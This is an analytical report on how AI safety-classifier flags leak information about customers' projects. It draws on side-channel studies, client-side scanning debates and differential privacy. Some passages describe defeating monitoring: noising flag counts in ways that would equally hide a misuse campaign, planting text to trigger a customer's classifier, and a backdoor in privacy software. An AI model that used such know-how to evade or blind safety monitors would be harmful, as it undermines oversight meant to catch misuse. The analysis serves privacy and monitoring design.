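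Mutual information fails differently, because it is an average. Smith compares two programs that handle a secret number. In a 32-bit version of his example, one program reveals the whole number an eighth of the time and almost nothing otherwise, while the other always reveals the last 5 bits. By mutual information, the first program looks slightly safer, leaking about 4.2 bits against 5. But an observer of the first program can guess the secret number correctly at least one time in eight, while an observer of the second has one chance in 134 million. Min-entropy leakage, which is about 29 bits for the first program, ranks them correctly. Flags can resemble the first program. A very narrow category can go months without a flag and then identify the project outright when one appears.

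*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) makes the same objection more generally. Mutual information suits a channel used many times, but an observer may get only one output or a few. The paper also describes g-leakage, which replaces the single correct guess with a payoff for each possible guess. With suitable payoffs, g-leakage would account for the rival's interest in a 32% chance.

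Min-entropy leakage has limitations beyond the zero in the example. Smith points out that it gives almost the same score to the program that reveals everything an eighth of the time and to one that always reveals all but the last three bits. An observer who may guess several times would prefer the second program. If a wrong guess would raise an alarm, the first might be better, because the observer can tell when it has revealed the secret. Smith also assumes that the probability of each possible secret is publicly known, which is not the case for a company's unannounced projects.

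A customer who does not know what its observers already believe could ask for a worst-case measure instead. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) analyses one such measure, maximal leakage, and proves that keeping it small is a stricter requirement than keeping mutual information small. The maximal leakage of the burst-or-normal report is 0.97 bits whether the observer starts at 1% or 50%. This figure seems more prudent for a contract, although it may overstate the danger from any particular observer.

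### A new category is a query to every customer

The provider can also choose the categories, which have been treated as fixed so far. If it added a category for work on one named virus, the new classifier would run on every customer's traffic. The provider would learn from the counts which customers worked on that virus, roughly how much, and from what date, without reading any prompts.

This resembles an argument about client-side scanning, in which software on a person's phone or computer searches private files for forbidden material and reports matches. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argue that whoever controls the list of targets decides what the software searches for, and that only policy stops the list from growing. Their example is Green Dam, a program that China ordered to be installed on all new PCs from 2009. Its makers advertised it as a pornography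 filter, but it also looked for phrases such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities.

The comparison is imperfect because a company that buys an AI service has agreed to monitoring and can switch providers, while a phone's owner might have no say. But AI monitoring is more flexible in two ways. Adding a category to a classifier that works from written instructions may require only a new paragraph. And because EFS and PSP examine stored conversations, a provider could in principle apply a new category to ones that predate it. A government that wanted to know who was working on something could ask the provider to add a category for it.

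Providers could publish their categories and let outsiders check them. Cryptographers have worked out much of this for image scanning, which compares images with a list of digital fingerprints of known images. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) gives practical protocols that let outside groups certify the list and let the operator prove that a particular lawful image is not on it. In the design described in *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023), the user's device treats a match as harmless unless the organisations that curate the list have signed the entry. A public, tamper-evident log lets anyone check the list's consistency over time.

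Abelson and colleagues doubt that such measures are enough. In 2021 Apple proposed to scan for child abuse images using only fingerprints that organisations in two separate jurisdictions had both supplied. Abelson and colleagues reply that Apple would have to keep enforcing this rule under government pressure, and that two friendly states could submit the same entry. They also see a conflict between secrecy and accountability, since nobody can publish the illegal images that would show what the list contains. Scheffler and colleagues themselves say that technology alone cannot fully settle whether the list and software deserve trust.

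The secrecy problem is milder for AI monitoring in one way, because category names can legally be published and, under both 2026 schemes, the customer receives a fuller alert than the provider and would probably notice if an unfamiliar category fired. The customer would not notice a category that never fired, though the provider would learn something from the absence of flags too. The problem is worse in another way, because a category's name does not show exactly what it covers. "Biology" could cover a handful of dangerous techniques or half of a drug company's work, depending on the classifier's instructions or training, and publishing those would help people evade it. A reasonable compromise might be for the contract to list the permitted categories and for an independent auditor to test each new version on lawful research and publish how often it fires. That would make a covert query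 riskier for the provider to attempt, though it would still depend on an honest auditor and on the provider running the version that the auditor tested.

### When lawful work and misuse produce the same counts

Even with an honest provider and a published list, a flag count cannot distinguish between two activities that add flags at the same rate, and no audit can change that. Suppose someone at the invented company were using the model to plan a biological weapon, and this also added 12 flags a day. Fourteen flags would be as likely under the weapon plan as under the vaccine project. The likelihood ratio between the two would be 1, so the count would not help an observer tell which was happening.

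Suppose the observer initially assigns a 1% probability to a lawful project and 0.01% to a misuse campaign. After a day with 14 flags, the probabilities are about 93% and 0.9%. Both have risen about 93-fold, so the lawful explanation is still a hundred times as likely. More days like this would make the observer surer that one of the two was under way, but would not change their relative likelihood.

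Legitimate activity and misuse can look alike. OpenAI gives threats disguised as routine research as one reason for looking across interactions, and says that wider context helps to tell the two apart. Abelson and colleagues describe the same problem in cruder tools, such as Europol's scans for some 5,000 words connected with drugs and guns. They expect that using such a list on everyone's devices would flag many law-abiding hunters, gun collectors and writers.

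A provider can try to distinguish the two explanations by recording more detail, which helps if misuse produces higher severity scores than vaccine research, or a different mix of categories. But any detail that separates them also tells the provider more about the lawful project. Alternatively, the provider can let the customer read the text and report back, as EFS does. This works well when the culprit is a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, but badly when the culprit is the company itself, because the provider then has to rely on the suspect's own report.

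Hiding the counts has the same problem. Any method that hid the vaccine project's 12 extra flags would also hide the weapons campaign's 12 extra flags, because it would have only the numbers to work with. Formal proofs about how much privacy a detector can allow start from this fact.

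## Experiments and field studies on inference from metadata

No published study appears to have measured what an observer can learn from AI safety flags. The evidence comes from studies of systems that resemble a flag stream in some way, such as encrypted chat traffic, motion-sensing cameras, phone records and shared security alerts. Unlike a Bayes calculation for an invented company, these studies often allowed researchers to check their guesses against the truth.

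### Logs of a router's choices

A router is a program that reads each request and sends it to either a cheap AI model or an expensive one. Companies can log the router's choices without logging content. Such a log, like a flag record, holds only the short output of a program that has read the text. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, measured what these logs reveal, using 1.7 million real requests from two public chat collections.

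Many logs also record the length of each request, so Chen compared sensitive requests with ordinary ones of similar length. One of the routers, RouteLLM, was trained on human preferences to predict when the expensive model would give the better answer, not to recognise subjects. But when Chen set it to send half of the ordinary requests to the expensive model, it sent medical requests there 31 percentage points less often than ordinary requests of similar length, and sexual requests 10 points more often.

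Chen then tried to distinguish people who asked medical questions in at least a fifth of their requests from people who never did, using only each person's first 20 logged choices. Given one random person from each group, an observer of RouteLLM's log would pick out the medical asker about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. With a router that sorts requests by subject, the figure was 92%. A flag carries a category, so the 92% is probably the closer comparison, but Chen calls it an upper estimate because that router's labels helped to choose which requests an AI judge examined. Only about 70% of the requests the judge marked as medical were medical according to the reference labels, short of the 85% Chen had required in advance. Chen therefore treats all the medical results as exploratory.

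The itemised log revealed little more than a total did. In a related test, an observer with the full list of choices and request lengths succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 72% for one who knew only how many requests went to the expensive model. If flags behave similarly, a provider that received only a count for each user would still learn most of what the individual records reveal about that user's subject.

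Chen also calculated how well the observer would do if the router's choice depended only on the subject of each request. This simple model predicted 83% after 20 requests, well above the 71% Chen measured. The router's choices varied a good deal from person to person, even among people who never asked about medicine, which made the signal harder to detect. The calculation that took an observer from 1% to 94% after a day with 14 flags makes a similar simplification, so Chen's result is a reason to think the 94% is too high even if the observer has the right baseline.

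Chen tested a defence that sent exactly half of each user's requests to the expensive model, so after any even number of requests the total gave an observer no information. But the rule kept each odd-numbered choice and made the next one its opposite, which left half of the original choices in the log, in order. An observer who knew this succeeded 73% of the time. A scheme that fixed the number of flags but let their order depend on the work could fail in the same way.

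### Encrypted conversations

Most chat services send an answer a few words at a time, as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet or when it arrives. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could work out the topic of a conversation from packet sizes and timing.

The researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They put each version to 28 commercial models 100 times, mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted traffic. They then trained machine-learning classifiers on 80 of the versions and tested them on the other 20 to see whether the classifiers could recognise new wordings.

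The score combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of target conversations found). Perfect separation scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. The best attack on each model scored between 71% and 100%. Most of the signal came from packet sizes, and attacks using timing alone typically scored around 70%. The timing result is more relevant to flags, because a stream of flags has times but nothing much like packet sizes.

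Because a real eavesdropper would be looking for something rare, McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a network with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, they estimated that the eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

A single false alarm could sharply change that projection. When McDonald and Bar Or raised the share of targets found to half, precision for four of the 17 models fell from 100% to 10.5%, the figure that one false alarm among about 2,340 background conversations would give. A test of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. At that rate, an eavesdropper who found a fifth of the targets would have about 50 false alarms for each correct one. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these numbers conservatively, though they also found that the attack improved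 with more training data.

They tested three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini, a model that proved unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add padding of random length to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send tokens (words or parts of words) in batches of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

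McDonald and Bar Or found that batching worked much better on most of the other models they tried, but could not explain why. Fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed fixes between August and October 2025, after the data had been collected. Some other providers declined to. The attack scores therefore describe how exposed these services were in mid-2025, and several should be harder to attack now.

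For the hypothetical drug company, this work matters most when the observer is a network eavesdropper. An eavesdropper who can recognise virology in the ordinary traffic has little need of the flags, so hiding them would achieve little unless the company's provider also disguised the conversations.

### Tasks and teams of agents

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, extended the work from one topic to several. They sent 60 prompts of six kinds, such as summaries, computer code and mathematics, to ten models, and tried to identify the kind from the encrypted answer. Their classifier was right 67.4% of the time on prompts it had not seen, against 16.7% for guesswork. (The paper's abstract gives 76.7%, which does not match its detailed results.)

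The researchers also recorded traffic from teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, including clinical reasoning and contract analysis. Using all the features of the traffic, the classifier identified the task about 86% of the time. When they removed packet sizes and data volumes, leaving the timing, pauses, direction and order of messages, accuracy fell to between 54% and 59%, still far above the 10% expected from guessing. This is some evidence that the timing and order of messages can reveal which task agents are doing, which would be worrying for a company whose agents trigger flags at characteristic points in a task.

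Such patterns may not transfer well between companies, so an observer who had learned to recognize virology work at one drug company might do considerably worse at another. In one version of the experiment, a central planner coordinated the agents, and in the other they talked to each other directly. A classifier reached 83% when trained and tested on the same arrangement, but only 52% when tested on the other one. The classification was also easy, since the classifier only had to choose among ten tasks it had seen in training. All the agents ran the same small model on the researchers' own server.

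*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which reviews several of these attacks, notes that the eavesdropper needs a recording point on the network and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and still doesn't know which user was responsible. A provider that receives flags has none of these difficulties. Its own software has already done the classification, and each flag arrives with an account attached. Packet traffic contains much more information than a flag stream, but it is much harder to interpret.

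### Cameras that report movement

A home security camera that uploads video when something moves is the closest physical analogue of a classifier that reports when it fires, because in both cases an event inside private premises triggers an outgoing message. In *A Smart Home is No Castle* (2017), researchers pointed a Nest camera at a white screen on which a black square changed position every two minutes. Each change produced a clear spike in the camera's encrypted traffic.

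*Your Privilege Gives Your Privacy Away* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) studied the same problem at a much larger scale, using data from a major camera service that covered 15.4 million video streams and 211,000 users. According to Queen Mary University of London, where one of the researchers worked, the rate at which a camera uploaded data showed when it had detected motion and whether someone was sitting or running. Past traffic also helped to predict when people would be active in the house, so a burglar could use the traffic data without seeing the video.

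*Your Privilege Gives Your Privacy Away* also reports that paying customers were more exposed than others because they used their cameras more heavily. Similarly, customers with more flags should be more exposed. Suppose a customer's flags halve during the lunch hour and are otherwise spread evenly over a nine-hour working day. With 400 flags a day, an observer could clearly see the lunch break in one day of records. With 4 a day, the observer would need about four months of records to see it as clearly.

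The camera studies are good evidence that event-triggered reports reveal routines, but weaker evidence that they reveal projects. A living-room camera records a few people, whose movements are what a burglar wants to know about. A safety classifier screens thousands of requests and flags a small part of them, for reasons that may have little to do with what an observer wants to know.

Observers can also read too much into such data. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2025) reconstructs a visit to a flat from encrypted wireless traffic and the approximate position of each device. It describes the resident moving from the office to the kitchen while a guest's device lies in the bedroom, and it interprets kitchen activity at that time of day as someone preparing a meal. That is plausible, but the traffic would look the same if the people there were only talking. Someone watching the drug company's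 flags would be tempted to make similar inferences, usually with less evidence.

### Telephone records

Phone records show who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. In *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016) collected such records from about 800 volunteers and tried to learn sensitive facts from the records.

Phone numbers were very informative because many belong to businesses that anyone can look up. The researchers inferred from the pattern of calls that one volunteer had multiple sclerosis and another had an irregular heartbeat. A third appeared to own a particular type of rifle, and a fourth appeared to have had an abortion. The researchers concluded that a fifth was setting up a marijuana-growing operation, because that person had called a home improvement store, locksmiths, a hydroponics dealer and a shop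 selling cannabis equipment within three weeks.

The researchers confirmed the heart condition and the rifle through public sources but did not confirm the other three inferences. These cases therefore show what a stranger would probably conclude, not how often the stranger would be right. The researchers checked more routine inferences, made by a program, against the volunteers' Facebook data. They describe their sample as small and unrepresentative and their machine-learning methods as fairly rudimentary, so a better-equipped observer might do better.

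The category in a flag record is like the phone number in a call record, and a more specific one reveals more. A flag labelled "biology" is like a call to some unknown doctor, while one labelled with a particular laboratory technique is more like a call to a hotline for one heart monitor. The marijuana case also shows that calls that would mean little alone can be revealing in combination. If the invented company's flags changed from biology to chemistry after some weeks, an observer might guess that the project had moved from studying a virus to making a drug against it, although neither label would reveal this by itself.

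### Planting an alert and watching for it

In all of these studies, the observer only watches. An outsider who can also trigger alerts may learn much more, as researchers found with a system for sharing warnings about internet attacks.

Organisations such as the SANS Internet Storm Center collect reports from sensors around the internet and publish summaries of the malicious traffic. They keep the sensors' addresses secret, because attackers who knew them would avoid them. Bethencourt, Franklin and Vernon (2005), in *Mapping Internet Sensors With Probe Response Attacks*, showed how an attacker could find them anyway. The attacker sends recognisable traffic to a group of addresses and waits for the next public report. If the traffic appears in it, the group contains a sensor, and the attacker can divide the group and test the parts. In simulations, even an attacker with limited resources could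 identify the sensors in less than a week. Bethencourt and colleagues also found serious weaknesses in several methods then used to anonymise such reports.

An outsider could do something similar with flags if a customer's AI system reads text from strangers, as a public chatbot or an agent that answers email does. Sending the system text that resembles dangerous biology would trigger the classifier and raise the customer's flag count. This could help an intruder who had access to a live flag database in which random codes replaced customers' names. The intruder could send such text to half of the candidate companies, check whether the count under a particular code rose, and then halve the remaining candidates in the same way. This would find the right company among 1,000 in about ten rounds. The method would reveal little to someone who already knew whose count it was.

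The method works only if the count is detailed enough to show a few extra flags and recent enough to connect them with their cause. Anthropic's published enforcement figures, which cover half a year, would be useless for it. The planted text would also appear in the customer's own alerts, where a security team might recognise it as an attack. An outsider who can plant flags can also fake a burst of them, so anyone using flag counts to spot a rival's new project would have to consider whether the burst was faked.

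Lincoln, Porras and Shmatikov (2004) had described this kind of danger a year earlier in *Privacy-Preserving Sharing and Correlation of Security Alerts*, warning that an attacker could provoke alerts to learn how an organisation's internal network was arranged. In their design, which does not require everyone to trust a central party, each organisation removes sensitive details from its alerts before sharing them but leaves enough for an analysis centre to compare alerts from different places. The alerts can also travel to the centre by a random route through other participants, which makes it hard to tell who sent them.

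AI providers have in effect adopted the first of these measures by reducing each alert to a category and a severity. Random routing, which Lincoln and colleagues used to protect the sender, would be much harder to adopt because it would remove the account identifier that providers need for enforcement. The sender's identity matters less to a centre that warns about internet worms, which mainly needs to know that a worm is spreading.

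### A map of a billion workouts

Providers might publish flag totals that combine many customers, on the assumption that this is much safer. The exercise app Strava made a similar assumption when it published a worldwide "heat map" of where its users ran and cycled. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Fitness Tracking & Privacy*, the map combined roughly a billion activities by 27 million users between 2015 and 2017.

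In January 2018, an Australian conflict analyst named Nathan Ruser noticed that Strava's map of its users' exercise clearly showed activity around American military bases in war zones, where soldiers had been wearing fitness trackers (Fortune, 2018). Known bases in Afghanistan and Syria appeared as bright lines against a dark background because few local people used the app, according to KQED's *Pentagon Reviews GPS Policies After Soldiers' Strava Tracks Are Seemingly Exposed*. Although the app had 27 million other users, hardly any exercised near the bases, so their activity did not hide the soldiers' runs as it would have in London or Amsterdam.

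A table of biology flags by country and month could fail in the same way. If 500 companies like the invented one contributed to a country's total, they would produce about 42,000 biology flags in three weeks without the virology project. The project would add 252 flags, which is close to the total's ordinary random variation of about 205. If the company were the only contributor in its country, the published figure would be its own flag count.

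The Strava case did less damage than the headlines suggested. Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) points out that local reports had already revealed most of the "secret" sites people found. People looked closely at bright patches where they already suspected a base. Activity at a known site can still be sensitive because it may show that people are using the site and where they go. Flags from a drug company with a publicly known virology department would raise the same concern.

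### Rarer signals and wrong labels

Flags are far rarer than packets, phone calls or router decisions. A router that sends half of its requests each way can reveal up to one bit per request, or 20,000 bits a day for the invented company. With one flag per 5,000 requests, a complete list of which requests set off a flag would contain at most about 55 bits a day. Most of the extra data in a router's log would reveal nothing about a secret project, but they give a machine-learning program much more to learn from.

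The scarcity of flags protects ordinary employees particularly well. Someone who made 40 requests a day and set off flags at the company's average rate would produce one about every 125 days. At that rate, it would take almost seven years to produce 20 flags, the number of decisions Chen's observer used per person. A virologist who produced most of the project's 12 daily flags would reach 20 in about two days. The results for individual users therefore have little bearing on most of a company's staff, but they may apply quite well to the few people whose work keeps setting off the classifier.

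Flags can also be wrong about a conversation's subject, which phone numbers seldom are. Chen's subject-sorting router labelled as "health" 27% of the opening messages that a separate filter had marked as sexual, and 24% of those marked as harassment. *Clio* (2024) reports false alarms in Anthropic's own monitoring of the consumer version of Claude. The classifiers had often flagged people who wanted help with a CV or a job application, as well as harmless programming questions about security or networking. An observer who saw only the flags might mistake a recruitment drive for misuse.

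Such errors hide a small project better than a large one. Suppose the classifier gave a quarter of the virology project's flags the wrong category. An observer would see 189 extra biology flags over three weeks instead of 252, on top of an expected 84, and would almost certainly notice them. A smaller project that added one flag a day would produce 21 extra flags over the same period, or 2.3 times the usual random variation. If a quarter of those were mislabeled, the excess would fall to 1.7 times, which an observer could easily dismiss as chance.

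The errors *Clio* describes were systematic, so they protect less than random errors would. An observer who knew that the classifier wrongly flagged CVs could allow for it, and the provider probably would know. None of these studies measured how much this knowledge would help. A company could test this by giving an outside analyst a year of its flag metadata and comparing the analyst's guesses about when projects began with the real dates.

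## Differential privacy applied to flag counts

A company could hide a burst by adding a random number to each flag count before the count leaves its systems. On a day with 14 flags, it might add −3 and send 11. Differential privacy provides a rule for choosing how large these random numbers should be. It guarantees that a published result is almost equally likely whether or not the data includes one protected unit, such as one flag or one project.

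### The guarantee

Imagine two sets of records, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one of them lacks the protected unit. A reporting method $M$ is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible reports,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S).$$

The two sets can be swapped in the formula, so the two probabilities are within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ of each other. That factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 22,000 when ε is 10, so a smaller ε means more privacy. Many systems use a slightly looser version that adds a tiny number δ to the right-hand side to allow for rare outcomes that break the bound.

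The factor also limits the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. An exact count of 14 biology flags had a likelihood ratio of 1,650 and raised an observer's belief in the hypothetical drug company's virology project from 1% to 94%. If the report protected the whole project at ε = 1, the ratio could not exceed 2.7, so a belief of 1% could not rise above 2.7%. This limit holds even if the observer knows the baseline rate perfectly and has unlimited computing power. Further processing of the report can't weaken it, so the provider can safely round negative counts up to zero. But the limit applies only to what the report adds, and an observer could still learn about the project from another source, such as a job advertisement.

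### Laplace noise

The usual way to meet the definition comes from Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. The size of the noise depends on the sensitivity, written $\Delta$, which is the most that one protected unit can change the reported numbers. The software draws a random number $z$ from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides:

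$$p(z) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2\Delta}\, e^{-\varepsilon |z|/\Delta}.$$

Removing the protected unit shifts the true count by at most $\Delta$, so the distance between the true count and any given report also changes by at most $\Delta$. By the formula, the probability of that report then changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, as the guarantee requires. The noise has scale $\Delta/\varepsilon$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\Delta/\varepsilon$.

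Flag counts are whole numbers, and a whole-number version of Laplace noise gives the same guarantee as continuous Laplace noise of the same scale. Sun and He (2025), in *VDDP*, prefer the whole-number version because numerical errors in the continuous one can leak information.

Sensitivity is a maximum, so the company has to set it in advance. The virology project adds 12 flags a day on average, but if its flags followed a Poisson distribution, it would add more than 12 on about 42% of days. Noise designed for 12 would not fully protect the project on those days unless the software dropped the extra flags, which would give the provider less information. For simplicity, suppose the project adds exactly 12 flags every day and the company has set its limit at 12.

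### One flag, one person or one project

The unit of privacy is what the guarantee hides, and it greatly affects the amount of noise. The table uses ε = 1 throughout.

| Unit of privacy | Sensitivity | Standard deviation of the noise in each daily count |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 1 | 1.4 |
| One project's flags on one day | 12 | 17 |
| One virologist who sets off 9 flags a day for 21 days | 189 | 267 |
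| The whole 21-day project | 252 | 356 |

If the unit is one flag, the burst stays visible because the noise raises the standard deviation of the company's ordinary count only from 2 to about 2.4. A noisy report of 14 flags would have a likelihood ratio of about 275 and would raise a 1% belief to about 73%. Three weeks of such reports would leave almost no doubt. Per-flag protection would suit an employee who once asked an odd question and wants nobody to be sure that it set off a flag, but it does little for the virologists.

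Under group privacy, each additional flag in a group can multiply the probability of a given report by another factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a method that protects one flag at ε = 1 protects a burst of 12 flags only at ε = 12. The permitted likelihood ratio is about 163,000, which would allow an observer to become almost certain that the burst occurred. To protect all 12 flags at ε = 1, the company would have to protect each one at ε = 1/12, which requires 12 times as much noise.

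That much noise hides the burst in any single day's count, because 12 extra flags are fewer than the standard deviation of 17. But the provider can add up the counts. Independent random numbers partly cancel, so the total over 21 days would have a standard deviation of about 78, including the ordinary variation in flags. The project adds 252 flags, more than three times that, so the provider could still detect it from the total.

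To hide all 21 days at ε = 1, each daily count needs noise with a standard deviation of 356. The company might report −210 flags one day and 480 the next. The noise in the 21-day sum would have a standard deviation of about 1,630, so the project's 252 flags couldn't be distinguished from noise, and neither could those of a misuse campaign of the same size. If the company instead sent only one total at the end of the three weeks, noise with a standard deviation of 356 would give the same guarantee, but the provider would have to wait for the total.

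Claims about differential privacy are often vague about the unit they protect. *Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Privacy* (2022) distinguishes item-level privacy, which covers one data point, from user-level privacy, which keeps the output roughly the same even if all of one person's data points change. Over three weeks, the two are almost the same for an employee who sets off one flag every 125 days, but they differ by a factor of 189 for the virologist in the table.

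Noise also affects narrow categories more than broad ones. In the narrow virus category, where the company normally has one flag every ten days, even per-flag noise at ε = 1 would turn a count of zero into three or more about one day in 27. The software can't avoid this by adding noise only on days with flags, because the provider would then know that an exact zero was real.

Adding noise to a flag count does not protect the rest of a flag record. If the company added noise to its daily count but also sent the time of each flag, the provider could work out the true count by counting the times. A private report would have to go out on a fixed schedule, whether or not there had been any flags, and leave out times, identifiers and case status.

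### Who adds the noise

In most uses of differential privacy, an organisation collects exact data and adds noise before publishing the results. A provider that did this with flags would already have seen the exact counts. The customer therefore has to add the noise before sending the report, but the provider then has to trust figures from a company that could be misusing the model.

*Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) describes how a dishonest publisher could alter a statistic and blame the difference on random noise. Nobody could ask the publisher to reveal the noise it added, because that would also reveal the exact statistic. With noise of 17, an honest company's count would be at least 12 too low on nearly one day in five, so a report of 4 on a day with 16 flags would not prove that the company had altered the count.

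Their solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Roughly, the publisher first locks in some secret random bits so that it can't change them later. The two sides then generate public random bits together. The noise depends on both sets, so the publisher can't steer the result and the provider can't work out the noise. Biswas and Cormode also prove that the method can't prevent both cheating by the publisher and snooping by the person checking unless it assumes limits on somebody's computing power.

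Sun and He report that the earlier method for such proofs takes more than 30 minutes for a single number at an ε of 0.001, and that theirs is between 50 and about 4 million times as fast. Speed matters less for flags than for most data, because a company that sent one count a day could probably tolerate a half-hour wait.

The customer has reason to check the software too. In 2026, Sun and He reported a way to hide a backdoor in a differential privacy program. Whoever planted the backdoor can learn far more from the output than the stated ε allows, while the output looks normal to everyone else. If Anthropic's EFS software also added noise, the customer would want evidence that the noise was genuine.

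Proofs about noise are of limited use if the company can remove flags from the count beforehand. The provider also needs to know that the classifier ran on every request. Trusted hardware could help. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) observe that systems which collect data from many devices have had to either add excessive noise on each device or trust the operator to add noise honestly. They propose processing the data inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and can prove to outsiders which program it is running.

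*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has since put such a system into production. Devices encrypt their data, and a key service releases the decryption keys only to approved programs. These programs are open-source and appear in a public log, so anyone can check that they apply differential privacy before releasing a result. If a flag system worked this way, it could run the classifier and add the noise in the same protected environment, and neither the customer nor the provider could alter either step unnoticed.

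Cheu and colleagues assume that the hardware's manufacturer does not collude with the operator, and they do not yet protect against leaks through the length of encrypted data or the timing of programs. If the classifier took longer to process suspicious conversations, an operator who could time it might detect a burst of flags without seeing any count.

### Reporting again and again

Every report that depends on the same protected unit weakens that unit's privacy guarantee. If the company sends two reports about a project, each at ε = 1, the project has a weaker overall guarantee of ε = 2. The maximum total ε allowed is called the privacy budget. Google's system stores its record of the used budget alongside the decryption keys, so an operator who wiped the record to reset the budget would also lose access to the data.

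If the unit of privacy is one flag, separate daily counts need less noise than a running total, because each flag appears in only one daily count. A flag from 1 January appears in every running total for the rest of the year, so if the company sent a fresh noisy total each day, it would have to divide that flag's privacy budget by 365. Each total would then need noise with a standard deviation of 516.

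Adding up the noisy daily counts avoids this, but the error grows with the square root of the number of reports. Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010) and Chan, Shi and Song (2011) independently found a method whose error grows much more slowly. *A Smooth Binary Mechanism for Efficient Private Continual Observation* (2023) explains that the method arranges the stream as a binary tree, in which each branching point holds the sum of everything below it. For one week of daily counts, it would keep sums for single days, for pairs of days and for the first four days, and add noise once to each. The total after seven days adds the noisy sums for days 1 to 4, days 5 and 6, and day 7. A flag on day 3 affects only the sums for day 3, days 3 and 4, and days 1 to 4.

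The tree's advantage is large when reports are frequent. Suppose the company reported every 15 minutes for a year and protected each flag at ε = 1. Adding up the 35,040 noisy counts would give the year's total an error of about 265. With the tree, each flag would affect at most 16 sums and each total would combine at most 15, so the error would never exceed about 88. With one report a day, the tree's error could reach 36 during the year, compared with 27 for simple addition, so the tree would not be worth using.

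Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026) prove in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* that no method with δ = 0 can have a largest expected error that grows more slowly than the tree's, even if it knows the whole stream in advance. The tree's error grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of reports. They also mention an earlier method for streams with few events. Its error depends mainly on the number of events, so it may suit flags.

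The proof and the method both assume that each event comes from a different individual. A virology project with 252 flags violates that assumption. To hide the whole project, the software would have to multiply the noise by 252. The error, now up to 88, could then reach about 22,000, while the company produces only about 1,460 biology flags in an ordinary year.

Monitoring has no end date, so any fixed budget for the whole stream eventually runs out. Kellaris and colleagues (2014) proposed a guarantee that instead covers every window of a chosen length. With a 21-day window and ε = 1, the company could use 1/21 of the budget each day and continue indefinitely. The noise in each daily count would again be 356. A 42-day project would have a guarantee of ε = 2, and a year-long project would have about 17, which is hardly any protection. Their method also saves budget by repeating the previous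 figure when a private test suggests that little has changed, so a company with steady counts would need less noise.

### Flags that cause other flags

When one alarming question triggers seven flags, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each flag protects the question only at ε = 7. The company could fix this by making the whole conversation the unit of privacy, if it knew which flags came from the same conversation and limited how many each conversation could contribute.

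Some flags do not belong to the protected unit but would not have occurred without it, and these are harder to deal with. Differential privacy compares the real records with the same records minus the protected unit. If the records are related, however, other records would also have been different without the unit. Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2011) argued that no privacy guarantee can be useful without some assumption about how the data arose.

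Suppose the virology project prompted the invented company's patent lawyers to ask questions that set off another 3 flags a day. The project would then cause 315 flags instead of the 252 the company had planned its noise around, and the privacy guarantee would weaken slightly, from ε = 1 to 1.25. The loss would be much greater if the company had protected only single flags, because per-flag noise doesn't account for the whole burst having a common cause. Related data can also help the company. If the virologists had come from a project that was already producing flags, the total would rise by less than 12 a day.

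Kifer and Machanavajjhala later developed a framework called Pufferfish, which makes such assumptions explicit. The designer lists the secrets, such as "a virology project is under way", the alternatives that an observer should not be able to tell apart, and the ways the data could plausibly have arisen. The guarantee covers all of the listed ways. This fits the company's problem better than counting flags does, because the secret is the project and not its records. But if the designer left out the patent lawyers, the guarantee would not cover the flags they caused.

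### Totals over many customers

Noise that would make one company's count useless barely affects a large total. In three weeks, 500 companies like the invented one would produce 42,000 biology flags. To hide any one company's 252-flag project at ε = 1, a single published total needs noise with a standard deviation of 356. That is less than 1% of the total but more than four times one company's ordinary count of 84.

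This works only if a trusted party or trusted hardware first adds up the exact counts. If each of the 500 companies added its own noise, the combined error would be nearly 8,000, or 19% of the total. Adding noise at each company also makes sabotage easier. Cheu, Smith and Ullman show in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) that when the privacy level is high, an attacker who controls a small fraction of the participants can completely obscure the pattern in everyone else's data. A few dishonest companies could make a noisy table of flags by category useless.

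A provider could use differentially private totals to see whether biology flags were rising across an industry or whether a classifier update had caused more false alarms. But the totals can't show which customer to investigate, which the provider needs to know for enforcement.

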